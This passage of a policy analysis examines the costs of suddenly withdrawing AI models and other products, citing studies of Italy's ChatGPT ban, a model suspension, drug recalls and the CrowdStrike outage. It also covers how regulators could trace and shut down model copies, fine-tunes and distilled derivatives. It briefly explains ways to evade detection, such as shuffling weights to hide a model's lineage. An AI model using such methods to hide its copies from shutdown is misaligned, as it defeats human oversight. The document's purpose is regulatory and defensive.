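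Closing the plant was probably the right decision, but officials should have prepared for the shortage first. They knew how much of the market Abbott supplied, and they could have drafted the import rules and arranged the flights during the months they were considering an inspection. In December 2022, Congress required manufacturers of infant formula and certain medical foods to notify the FDA of production interruptions and to keep plans for dealing with them.

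## Measured effects of sudden withdrawal

Governments rarely measure the losses a withdrawal caused. Researchers have done so in a few cases, including Italy's ChatGPT ban, the valsartan recalls and the suspension of Fable 5. Nearly all of them measured what people lost when a product was withdrawn, and very few measured the harm that the withdrawal prevented. Their results therefore help estimate C, the cost of withdrawal in the earlier inequality, but not how much an order reduced the risk.

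### Difference-in-differences

Suppose programmers finish less work after their government blocks a chatbot. The block might be responsible, but so might a public holiday. The difference-in-differences method deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the affected group's averages before and after the event, and C₁ and C₂ are the comparison group's.

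In an invented example, programmers in the country with the block finish 20 tasks a week before it and 17 after. Programmers in a neighboring country, which has the same holiday but no block, go from 22 to 21. The estimated effect of the block is (17 − 20) − (21 − 22) = −2, a loss of two tasks a week. A simple before-and-after comparison in the first country would give a loss of three.

The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes they would have changed similarly without the block. To judge whether that is true, researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, or run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis as if the block had happened at another time. If they find an "effect" at that time, something other than the block was driving the groups apart.

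With data on individuals, researchers usually fit an equation such as

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + βD_it + ε_it

Y_it is what person i produced on day t, α_i is that person's usual level, and λ_t is the effect of anything that affected everyone that day. D_it is 1 for affected people after the event and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect, and ε_it is noise. Researchers normally report β with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the study did not detect an effect, but a large effect may still be possible if the interval is wide.

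### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best-known result from the 2023 ban is that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent over the first two working days. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which uses a sample of more than 8,000 people to compare users in Italy with users in Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

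That 50 percent refers only to releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent published a release on a given day, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths of the usual rate. The fall had faded by the third working day. Broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation.

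A year later the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant effect on overall output. About 23 percent of users did some productive work on GitHub on a given day, and the estimated change was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.9 to +2.1. That interval is hard to reconcile with a relative fall of more than about 4 percent, so the earlier 50 percent estimate is a poor guide to the ban's effect on overall output.

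After losing ChatGPT, Italian users' daily chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 percent. Less experienced users, however, produced slightly more, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that wrong answers had been wasting novices' time, or that the chatbot had been a distraction. They measured experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, which is a crude guide because a veteran can open a new account.

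Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found instead that novices gained most from access to ChatGPT. They compared Italy with France and Portugal week by week, including the weeks after ChatGPT returned, and found that access raised developers' productivity by 6.4 percent. Losing a chatbot may help beginners concentrate for a few days but slow them down over several weeks. The two studies also measured output differently, which could explain the different results.

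Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot as a substitute during the ban, and many people evaded the block. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, according to the economists' 2023 paper. Over the week, the number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. The small effect on output is therefore partly due to people who still had access to ChatGPT. A VPN would not have helped anyone reach Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere.

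### Analysts and investors during the same ban

Financial analysts seem to have adapted less easily. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied 177 analysts who covered 112 Italian companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy. The study compared them with analysts elsewhere who followed the same company, so news about the company could not explain a difference. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely to issue a forecast, relative to those elsewhere.

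The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), strengthened this result by using software to detect AI-written text in analysts' reports. AI use fell among analysts in Italy, and the effects were larger for those whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted. Forecasts also became less accurate. Detection software makes mistakes, but the pattern is what one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause. The researchers suggest that employees of large companies often can't use a VPN on the office network, whereas many programmers on GitHub work independently.

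The 2023 version also reported a much larger effect, on share prices. Italian firms in industries where ChatGPT could do more of the work lost about 9 percent of their value relative to similar European firms. Four weeks without a chatbot cannot explain a loss that large. Even losing an entire month's profit would reduce the value of a company worth 15 years of profits by only about 0.6 percent. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have feared stricter regulation to come, or something else may have hurt these firms that spring.

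The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that their results cannot measure welfare, because share prices leave out much of what matters to consumers and employees. The ban was meant to protect personal data, but neither the programming studies nor the financial ones estimated the value of that protection.

### Programmers who lost Fable 5

Only one study, Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), appears to have measured the effects of the June 2026 suspension. It relies on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which can record which model helped with a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a project). The study follows 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown and compares them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

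When Fable 5 was available, projects merged (accepted) 1.4 percentage points more of its users' pull requests within seven days than during the suspension. The 95 percent interval was −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small benefit. These developers did not slow down during the suspension, when they opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

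Almost everyone had switched models within a day. During the suspension, about 75 percent of the pull requests in the study named Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, 27 percent of pull requests named it, down from 82 percent before the shutdown. The later share is lower partly because one developer habitually left out the model's name, but many people evidently saw little reason to go back.

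Hua's measure could easily miss a real loss. Developers merged 95 percent of a sample of these pull requests themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied. Projects already accepted about 93 percent of the group's pull requests before Fable 5, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. Only about 1 percent of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so the study covers a small part of the tool's use.

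The evidence suggests that suspending a three-day-old model does little harm to ordinary programming when a slightly weaker one is available in the same tool. The study does not cover companies that were building products on Fable 5 or security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

### Patients after the valsartan recalls

Health records allow more thorough measurement because they show who replaced a product and what happened to those who did not. Cynthia Jackevicius and her colleagues followed 55,461 people in Ontario aged 65 or older who were taking recalled valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, in July 2018. They compared monthly hospital visits in the 18 months before the recall with those in the six months after, according to The Hospitalist's *ED visits for hypertension in month after the 2018 recall spiked 55%* (2019).

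*Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (American College of Cardiology, 2019) reported that within a month of the recall, about 74 percent of patients had switched to a related drug and 9 percent to unrecalled valsartan. But after three months, 10.7 percent still had not filled a prescription for any alternative.

Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11 percent of patients a month to 0.17 percent just after the valsartan recall. That is a 55 percent increase, but in a group this size it means roughly 94 visits a month instead of 61. A change that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). Healio's *ED visits spike, prescribing patterns change in wake of valsartan recall* (2019) reports that the researchers could not tell whether these patients had lost control of their blood pressure or just needed a new prescription. Hospital admissions for high blood pressure did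 not change. Emergency visits and admissions for strokes and mini-strokes did not rise immediately, but later trended upwards by 6 and 8 percent.

The Ontario study had no comparison group, so other changes in 2018 could have contributed. Two American studies had comparison groups, but their results differ on how soon patients were harmed. *A Retrospective Cohort Study of the 2018 Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls* (Devine, Tadrous and colleagues, 2024) matched 76,934 valsartan users with similar patients on other drugs. In the next six months, the valsartan users had a 22 percent higher risk of hospital care for heart attacks, strokes, heart failure or high blood pressure (95 percent interval, 15 to 29 percent).

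Kim, Roberts and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 86,507 patients taking recalled drugs with 123,583 taking others in *Changes in blood pressure, medication adherence, and cardiovascular-related health care use*. They found no increase in hospital visits for major heart problems or strokes in the first 90 days, but 1.4 extra visits per 1,000 patients in each later quarter, a rise of about 9 percent. They considered the overall effect on health minimal.

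The second result is a more reliable estimate of the recalls' effect. If valsartan users were already sicker in ways the matching missed, Devine's comparison would count that difference as an effect of the recall, whereas Kim and colleagues subtracted existing differences. They attribute the small effect to the many similar drugs available. For example, *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* (Rudolph, Enners and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 8 million people in Germany took drugs of this type and only 2.25 million of them took valsartan. Manufacturers were already making the substitutes in large quantities.

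This is also one of the few cases with an official estimate of the harm the withdrawal was meant to prevent. The European Medicines Agency calculated that if 100,000 patients took the most contaminated valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years, 22 more would develop liver cancer during their lives (*Hypertension trials update*). An extra 1.4 hospital visits per 1,000 patients in each of five quarters would total about 700 visits per 100,000 patients.

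The recalls may well have harmed more of these patients in the short run than they protected, although the number of extra hospital visits is uncertain and a visit is not equivalent to a cancer. That does not make the recalls a mistake, because without them the contamination might have continued for many more years and reached many more people. But the possible short-term harm supports the FDA's advice that patients keep taking their tablets until they had a replacement.

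### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. No government ordered the outage, but it shows what can happen when software inside other organisations' systems stops working without warning. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately severe because large organisations with critical services used CrowdStrike heavily.

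CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet installed it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand, one at a time. The company reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the CrowdStrike outage's effect on hospitals by regularly checking whether the hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. According to Digital Health Insights, 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data, or about 34 percent, had a detectable disruption. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reported that more than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients use directly. The researchers counted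 unresponsive systems, not patients harmed. They also could not confirm that each hospital ran CrowdStrike, and a separate Microsoft cloud failure at about the same time may explain some of the outages.

The financial losses are less certain because they are estimated with models. Digital Health Insights gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion for the 500 largest US companies and nearly $2 billion for health care. Analysts produce such figures by assuming how many firms an outage hit, how long each was down and how much an hour of downtime costs. They can show that the loss was in the billions, but the range is too wide for a close comparison of costs and benefits.

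An order to remove CrowdStrike would have been much less disruptive than this failure, since the computers would have kept running without it. The failure is a better guide to losing something that other systems need in order to work. Hospitals could not switch to another supplier during the failure and had to use manual procedures until someone repaired their machines.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

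Some users reject a substitute even when it can do the same tasks. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after an angry reaction, then announced in early 2026 that it would end other companies' API access to the model that February. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

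*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,400 posts from this movement by theme. Around 30 percent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. Another 10 percent were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. People also complained that they had little notice and that the replacements suited them poorly.

Some of the losses people described were practical. One creative professional quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) called the lack of notice "a huge blow to business". Others had lost something closer to a companion. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning."

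Many users felt that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested that complaint with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and found no loss of empathy. It treats the protests as a kind of grief over a lost attachment. That may be right, but the distress is still real, and good test scores for a new model would not be enough to relieve it.

These studies have no comparison group, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. The studies show what kinds of harm a withdrawal can cause but not how common each one is. They suggest that the length of time people have used a model matters. Fable 5's users had had access to it for three days, while some of GPT-4o's users had relied on it for over a year and were still protesting six months after its first removal. An emergency order against a long-established model could harm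 users in ways that the Fable 5 study would not have detected.

### AI agents at work when a model disappears

In most of these studies, people noticed the loss almost immediately and could decide how to respond. However, AI agents now carry out long tasks with nobody watching. If an agent's model goes offline at 10 p.m. when the agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, the staff may not find out until morning, and the partial transfer could leave them worse off than if it had never started.

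Hua's study can't show how often interrupted tasks caused problems in June 2026, although it covers Claude Code, which is an agent. It leaves out the weekend after the shutdown because pull requests from those days might contain code written with Fable 5. That was reasonable for comparing the two models, but interrupted tasks would have caused most of their problems that weekend. A merge rate would also leave out any task that failed before it produced a pull request.

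Agents could also recover faster than people. If a developer has set up a second model in advance, software can send the next request there within seconds, and a task that saves its progress can resume where it stopped. The second model might still misread the first one's plan or be unable to finish it. Losses would probably range from almost nothing at a well-prepared company to something closer to those from the CrowdStrike failure at a company whose systems depend on a single model.

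AI developers and cloud companies could measure the effects of sudden withdrawal from their own records. They could count the agent tasks running when Fable 5 went offline, then check how many finished on another model, how many restarted from the beginning and how many nobody resumed. Tasks running on Opus 4.8 that evening would be a natural comparison group.

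## Whether a model's copies and derivatives can be withdrawn

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because only Anthropic and a few cloud companies held its weights. A model's weights can also be stored in a customer's data centre, in a public repository or on a private individual's laptop. Even if nobody else has the weights, another model may have gained some of the original's abilities by being trained on its answers. Different people would have to withdraw each copy or derivative, and proving that they have all done so becomes harder as copies spread.

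### Copies on known servers

The developer controls its own servers, but an inspector would need the server logs to confirm that both staff and customers have stopped using the model. Suspension is easier to prove than deletion because the weights stay on disk and the inspector only has to establish that nobody is running them. To prove deletion, the inspector would have to establish that no backup survives anywhere.

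Where a cloud company controls access to a model, as AWS does on Bedrock, an order addressed to both the developer and the cloud company would save the time the developer spends asking the cloud company to withdraw it. An inspector can check whether the model has been withdrawn by sending requests, but has to try every region and product through which the cloud company sells it.

Many providers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the result under a private name. If the provider stored the result as an adapter, it stops working when the original model does. If the provider stored a complete second set of weights, it can stop that copy, but has to do so separately. Its billing records should show every training job that started from the suspended model.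 The customer also loses its fine-tuning work, because an adapter made for one model generally won't fit another.

When a model runs on a customer's private installation, the customer usually has to remove it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. A developer could supply software that needs a new licence key every week and then withhold the next key, but a customer with an isolated network may refuse to depend on weekly keys. Without them, the proof of removal is a sworn statement and perhaps an inspector's visit.

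Private copies can also leak. In January 2024, an employee at an early customer of the French developer Mistral posted a compressed copy of an unpublished Mistral model online, where it became known as Miqu. After that, Mistral could no longer withdraw the model through that customer alone.

### Families in public repositories

A repository such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page quickly, and anyone can check that the page is gone. It can also find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method misses derivatives.

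Derivatives account for a large share of model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21 percent of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 percent to models trained further on large amounts of general text, and 4 percent to quantized models. If one model's family followed that pattern, an order that named only the original would not cover at least 41 percent of the family's downloads.

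Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A takedown in the first weeks would therefore prevent many more derivatives than one a year later. They also found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. A licence clause requiring users to stop using a model on request might well disappear within a generation or two of derivatives.

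Taking down a model can also make the remaining models in its family harder to trace. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for inferring which model came from which, but the method assumes that no generation is missing. If a repository deletes a parent model before anyone has recorded its weights, investigators lose the link between its ancestors and its descendants. Officials should have the repository keep a sealed copy of any model it takes down.

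### A lineage test, step by step

When an uploader doesn't name a model's parent, investigators have to test for it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative keeps many of its parent's habits. The test has five steps:

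1. Choose, say, 1,000 short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. A famous quotation would be useless, because almost every model completes it in the same way.
2. Send each prompt to the suspect and to the possible parent, and record the first token (a word or part of one) that each produces. Call the share of prompts on which they agree μ.
3. Repeat this with the suspect and several control models, which have similar abilities but are not the suspect's ancestors. Call the agreement with control model i μᵢ.
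4. For each control, calculate the probability of a gap at least as large as the one between μ and μᵢ if the suspect were really no closer to the possible parent. This probability is the p-value.
5. Declare the suspect a derivative only if every p-value is small enough. With ten controls there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

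In an invented example, the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 330. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where T is the number of prompts and m is the average of the two proportions. Here z = 0.07 / √(2 × 0.365 × 0.635 / 1,000), or about 3.25, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006. That is below even the strictest threshold of 0.005. The other controls agree with the suspect less often, so their p-values are smaller still, and the test declares the suspect a derivative.

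Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it identified as derivatives really were. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also misidentified more models, because the test began to pick up resemblances between models that merely had similar training. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied set of models, fewer than 10 percent of the models identified as derivatives really were.

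The 2025 test did much worse in a later comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) set each method to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated model pairs, then measured how many related pairs it detected. The 2025 test detected 19.4 percent, and the paper's own test detected 87.8 percent. Much of the gap came from prompt format, because many of the suspected derivatives used a chat format while the parent's fingerprint came from plain text. When every model received plain text, the new test detected 89.8 percent and the strongest older one detected 81.6 percent.

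Stemma tests whether a suspect model was derived from a parent model by looking for shared mistakes. It picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model rarely answers that way, then checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers.

Even a 1 percent error rate is a serious problem in a search of a whole repository. Hugging Face has about 442,000 text-generation models. If 1,000 of them were derivatives of a banned model, Stemma would find about 878 and wrongly flag about 4,400 others, so only about one in six flagged models would be a derivative. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for enforcement. A sensible regulator would use such a test to make a shortlist, then examine the weights.

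### Tests that examine the weights

Investigators can get much stronger evidence that two models are related when they have both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two models that started separately should not correspond in detail. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The test still worked on a model that had been trained further on 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Mistral's leaked model, Miqu, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

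Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but defeats the simplest version of this test. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that realigns the units first. It still worked after shuffling and even after whole layers were retrained, but it no longer gives exact probabilities.

*modelDNA* speeds up the search by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. In its main trial, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, though with so few comparisons the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3 percent. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For a merge whose maker had published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent, its estimates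 were within about one percentage point.

Given that precision, whoever drafts an order would have to decide whether a model that is 30 percent derived from a banned one also counts as banned. Ancestry is only a rough guide to danger. A small, heavily compressed derivative may have lost the ability that worried officials, while an unrelated model may have it. Officials could use lineage tests to decide which models to examine, then test those models for the dangerous ability.

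### Downloaded weights

Once someone has downloaded a model, only people with access to the machine can delete it. A government could make possession illegal, but nobody can prove that they have not kept a copy on a disconnected drive, so the best available evidence is a sworn statement.

Officials have some leverage over the largest models because of their size. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to run it quickly have to rent computers, and the rental company could refuse to run it. To enforce that refusal, the company would have to inspect its customers' private files or trust their descriptions of them. Such a refusal would not stop people from running a model that fits on a laptop, because they do not need to rent a computer.

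An order against one developer also does not affect comparable models whose weights are already public, such as the one that matched Fable 5's disputed results in Anthropic's tests.

### Distilled models

Distilled models are the hardest to find because they don't share weights with the model they learned from. The tests by Zhu and colleagues classify them as independent, and modelDNA can't detect them. Investigators have to look for traces in the suspect model's writing or in the probabilities it assigns to other models' answers.

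Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested ways to identify the "teacher" model whose answers were used to train a suspect model. They found that examining the suspect model alone is unreliable, because some text may be easy for a model to predict whoever wrote it. Their method compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which teacher's answers have become easier to predict. It identified the right teacher almost every time in controlled experiments with 19 distilled models. But each model had only one teacher in the experiments, and a commercial model may have learned from several.

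Rawat's method needs an earlier version of the model that had not yet learned from the teacher, and one may not be available. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the method on mathematics questions. It identified the teacher of all 12 models when given the right version, but of only 3 when mistakenly given one that had already learned from the teacher. Their own test instead compares grammatical patterns in the models' answers, such as typical sequences of nouns and verbs. It traced all 12 to DeepSeek-R1, although other groups had trained the models further since the distillation. The trial was narrow, because all 12 descend from just two distilled models with the same teacher. The researchers also caution that finding no match doesn't prove there was no distillation.

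Developers can make detection easier by building a watermark into a model before release. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that gives a model a slight statistical preference for certain words. Models distilled from the watermarked ones picked up the preference. The detector flagged about 80 percent of their texts, but at most 1.4 percent of texts from comparable models without the watermark. At those rates, it would flag about 16 of 20 texts from a distilled model and, on average, fewer than one of 20 from a comparable model, so a sample that size can give strong evidence of distillation.

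Developers can also use their own logs of the questions that the suspect model's owner sent to the teacher. The audit in *Poster* (2026) uses these to test whether the suspect learned from the teacher's answers. It works only if the developer can tell which accounts belonged to that owner. Even if one of these tests identified a distilled model, officials would still have to order whoever runs it to switch it off.

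### An invented release

Suppose a company sells access to a model called Heron and later publishes its weights. A year later, 50,000 sets of weights exist that someone could run:

- 297 on the developer's servers (the original and 296 fine-tuned versions);
- 103 on the servers of three cloud resellers;
- 100 in private installations;
- 500 in a public repository, of which 300 don't name Heron as their parent;
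- 48,980 on the computers of people who downloaded them;
- 20 in distilled models.

Suppose also that 55 percent of use goes through the developer, 25 percent through resellers, 5 percent through private installations, 14 percent through downloaded copies and 1 percent through distilled models. The table shows the running total as officials add each order.

| Order addressed to | Copies reached | Share of copies | Share of use stopped |
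|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 297 | 0.6% | 55% |
| The resellers | 400 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Private customers | 500 | 1.0% | 85% |
| The repository | 963 | 1.9% | 85% |
| Everyone who downloaded a copy | 35,249 | 70.5% | 95% |

The repository's figure assumes that it finds 87.8 percent of the undocumented derivatives, the rate in Stemma's trial. Removing the pages does not stop existing use. The last row assumes that 70 percent of people comply, as in a typical US car recall, which is probably too high because a file is easier to hide than a car. If the order to downloaders named only Heron, and 41 percent of their copies were derivatives, the combined orders would reach about 42 percent of all copies.

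If the company had never published the weights, there would be at most 520 sets. Orders to the developer and resellers would reach 77 percent of them, and extending the orders to the private customers would raise that to 96 percent.

Which column matters depends on the danger. If Heron gives bad medical advice, stopping 80 percent of its use would prevent most of the harm. But if Heron can help someone attack a hospital's computers, one remaining copy may be enough for an attack, and the people most likely to keep a copy are those who want to misuse it.

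### Orders to delete trained models

The FTC's order against Everalbum is one of several that required companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* dates the remedy to 2019 and describes how the FTC has since widened it. The orders follow long investigations, so they offer little guidance on acting quickly, but they show how to define derivatives.

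According to the FTC, Everalbum turned on face recognition for most users of its photo app without asking, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under its new name, Paravision, the company filed its own account of how it had complied, in addition to the sworn statements it had to give about the deletion.

In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. WW had to delete data it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent, along with any algorithms derived from it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled in 2023 after it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and wrongly flagged customers. It had to delete photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024). Other settlements that year required deletions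 by Amazon's camera company Ring and by an education technology company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The wording of the Rite Aid order might be broad enough to cover a model distilled from one of the banned models. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Rite Aid had to tell other companies holding its images to delete them and anything they had built from them, but those companies had not agreed to the order.

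Models trained on an investigated company's data may be held by another company, as a 2026 case shows. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, which trained face-recognition models on them. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026. The proposed order prohibits them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Clarifai, which was not accused of wrongdoing, had held the photos for nearly 12 years. It certified on 7 April that it had deleted them and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

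A regulator could take a fingerprint of a model before the company deletes it, rather than rely only on the company's report of the deletion. modelDNA's fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes, far too small to rebuild a model from but large enough to compare with the company's next product. Without a fingerprint, deleting the model also destroys the best evidence that a later one descends from it.

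The FTC may use the remedy less often in future. Law360 reported that, on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out.

### Finding Log4j inside other products

The Log4j emergency of December 2021 shows how hard it is to find a component that users don't know they have. Log4j is free code that Java programs use to record events. Attackers could take over a program by getting it to record specially written text, even in a username. Google engineers counted more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the faulty code, most of them indirectly through another package.

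CISA's emergency directive of 17 December gave agencies until 23 December to list their internet-facing systems, check the software on them against a public list of affected products, and update, protect or remove whatever matched. They had to report the results by 28 December. The public list was the most useful part because it let suppliers and researchers share their findings, so each agency did not have to examine every product itself.

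The work still took one cabinet department a reported 33,000 hours, or roughly 16 people working for a year. A federal review board concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer.

An AI model can be hidden inside other software in the same way. A hospital might buy software that summarises patients' records without knowing that it runs a fine-tuned, quantized version of Heron. A model can be harder to find than Log4j, which had recognisable file names and code, because a supplier can rename a model and change every weight in it. An order covering derivatives would work much better if suppliers already had to list the models in their products, because agencies could search those lists on the first day instead of writing to every supplier.

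### Deleting code from private computers

US authorities have sometimes removed dangerous code from private computers without asking the owners first. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds of servers still had them weeks later. In April, a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to delete them. Agents identified the exact location of each web shell, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the web shell's file.

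The FBI used a similar method against PlugX, malicious software that hackers backed by China had installed on Windows computers. The French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled it, and French police took over the system. PlugX already contained a command to delete itself, according to Courthouse News, so the authorities only had to send it. The Justice Department obtained nine warrants, starting in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that Sekoia's technique was also used in ten countries under a separate legal framework.

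The owners had not consented to either operation, so the FBI relied on warrants to enter their computers. It tried to notify them only afterwards, which gave them no chance to object first. In the PlugX case, it tried to reach them through their internet providers, and the court let the government delay public disclosure until January.

The limits on the FBI's operations were especially important. The FBI tested the PlugX commands first and found that they did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. In the Exchange operation, it removed only the web shells and did not fix the underlying flaw or look for other malicious software, so owners who did nothing more were still vulnerable. A wider operation would have protected them better, but it would have given agents much more control over computers whose owners were not suspected of anything.

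The FBI went slightly further in 2024 with routers that Russian military intelligence was using. It deleted malicious files and also changed the routers' settings to block remote management. The Justice Department stressed that the change was reversible and would protect the routers until their owners could secure them.

This approach is poorly suited to downloaded model weights. Malware has no lawful use for the owner of an infected computer, while people download models deliberately and usually legally. Congress would probably have to make possession illegal before a court would let agents delete the files. PlugX also contacted a server and ran the commands it received. A file of weights does neither, so agents would have to break into computers and search private files to find one, an intrusion the earlier warrants avoided. They would also need a lineage test to recognise derivatives,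 and a false match could lead them to delete someone's lawful work.

### California's "full shutdown"

California's bill SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a model at a cost of more than $100 million unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy and derivative the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

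The bill counted unmodified copies, versions with limited fine-tuning and combinations with other software as derivatives, but did not list distilled models. Anyone else who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning became the developer of a new model and had to be able to shut it down.

The most important words in the definition were "controlled by a developer". For Heron, they would have covered the 297 copies on the company's servers and perhaps some of the resellers' copies, but none of the downloads. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accuses opponents of misrepresenting provisions of the bill, including the scope of this "kill switch" requirement. The limit meant that a company that publishes its weights could comply, but it left out the copies that are hardest to withdraw. Newer bills have to make the same choice about open weights.

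SB 1047 included one measure that could have affected other people's copies. According to a California Assembly analysis, companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources those customers were using to train an advanced model. The requirement covered training, so it would not have stopped a customer from running a downloaded model.

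The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. California lawmakers later considered a weaker rule in amendments to another bill. According to a separate California Assembly analysis, the amendments would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

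## Legal powers in force and proposed

European Union law lets a regulator take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The United States has no equivalent law, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls. Members of Congress have since proposed several replacements.

### The European Commission's withdrawal power

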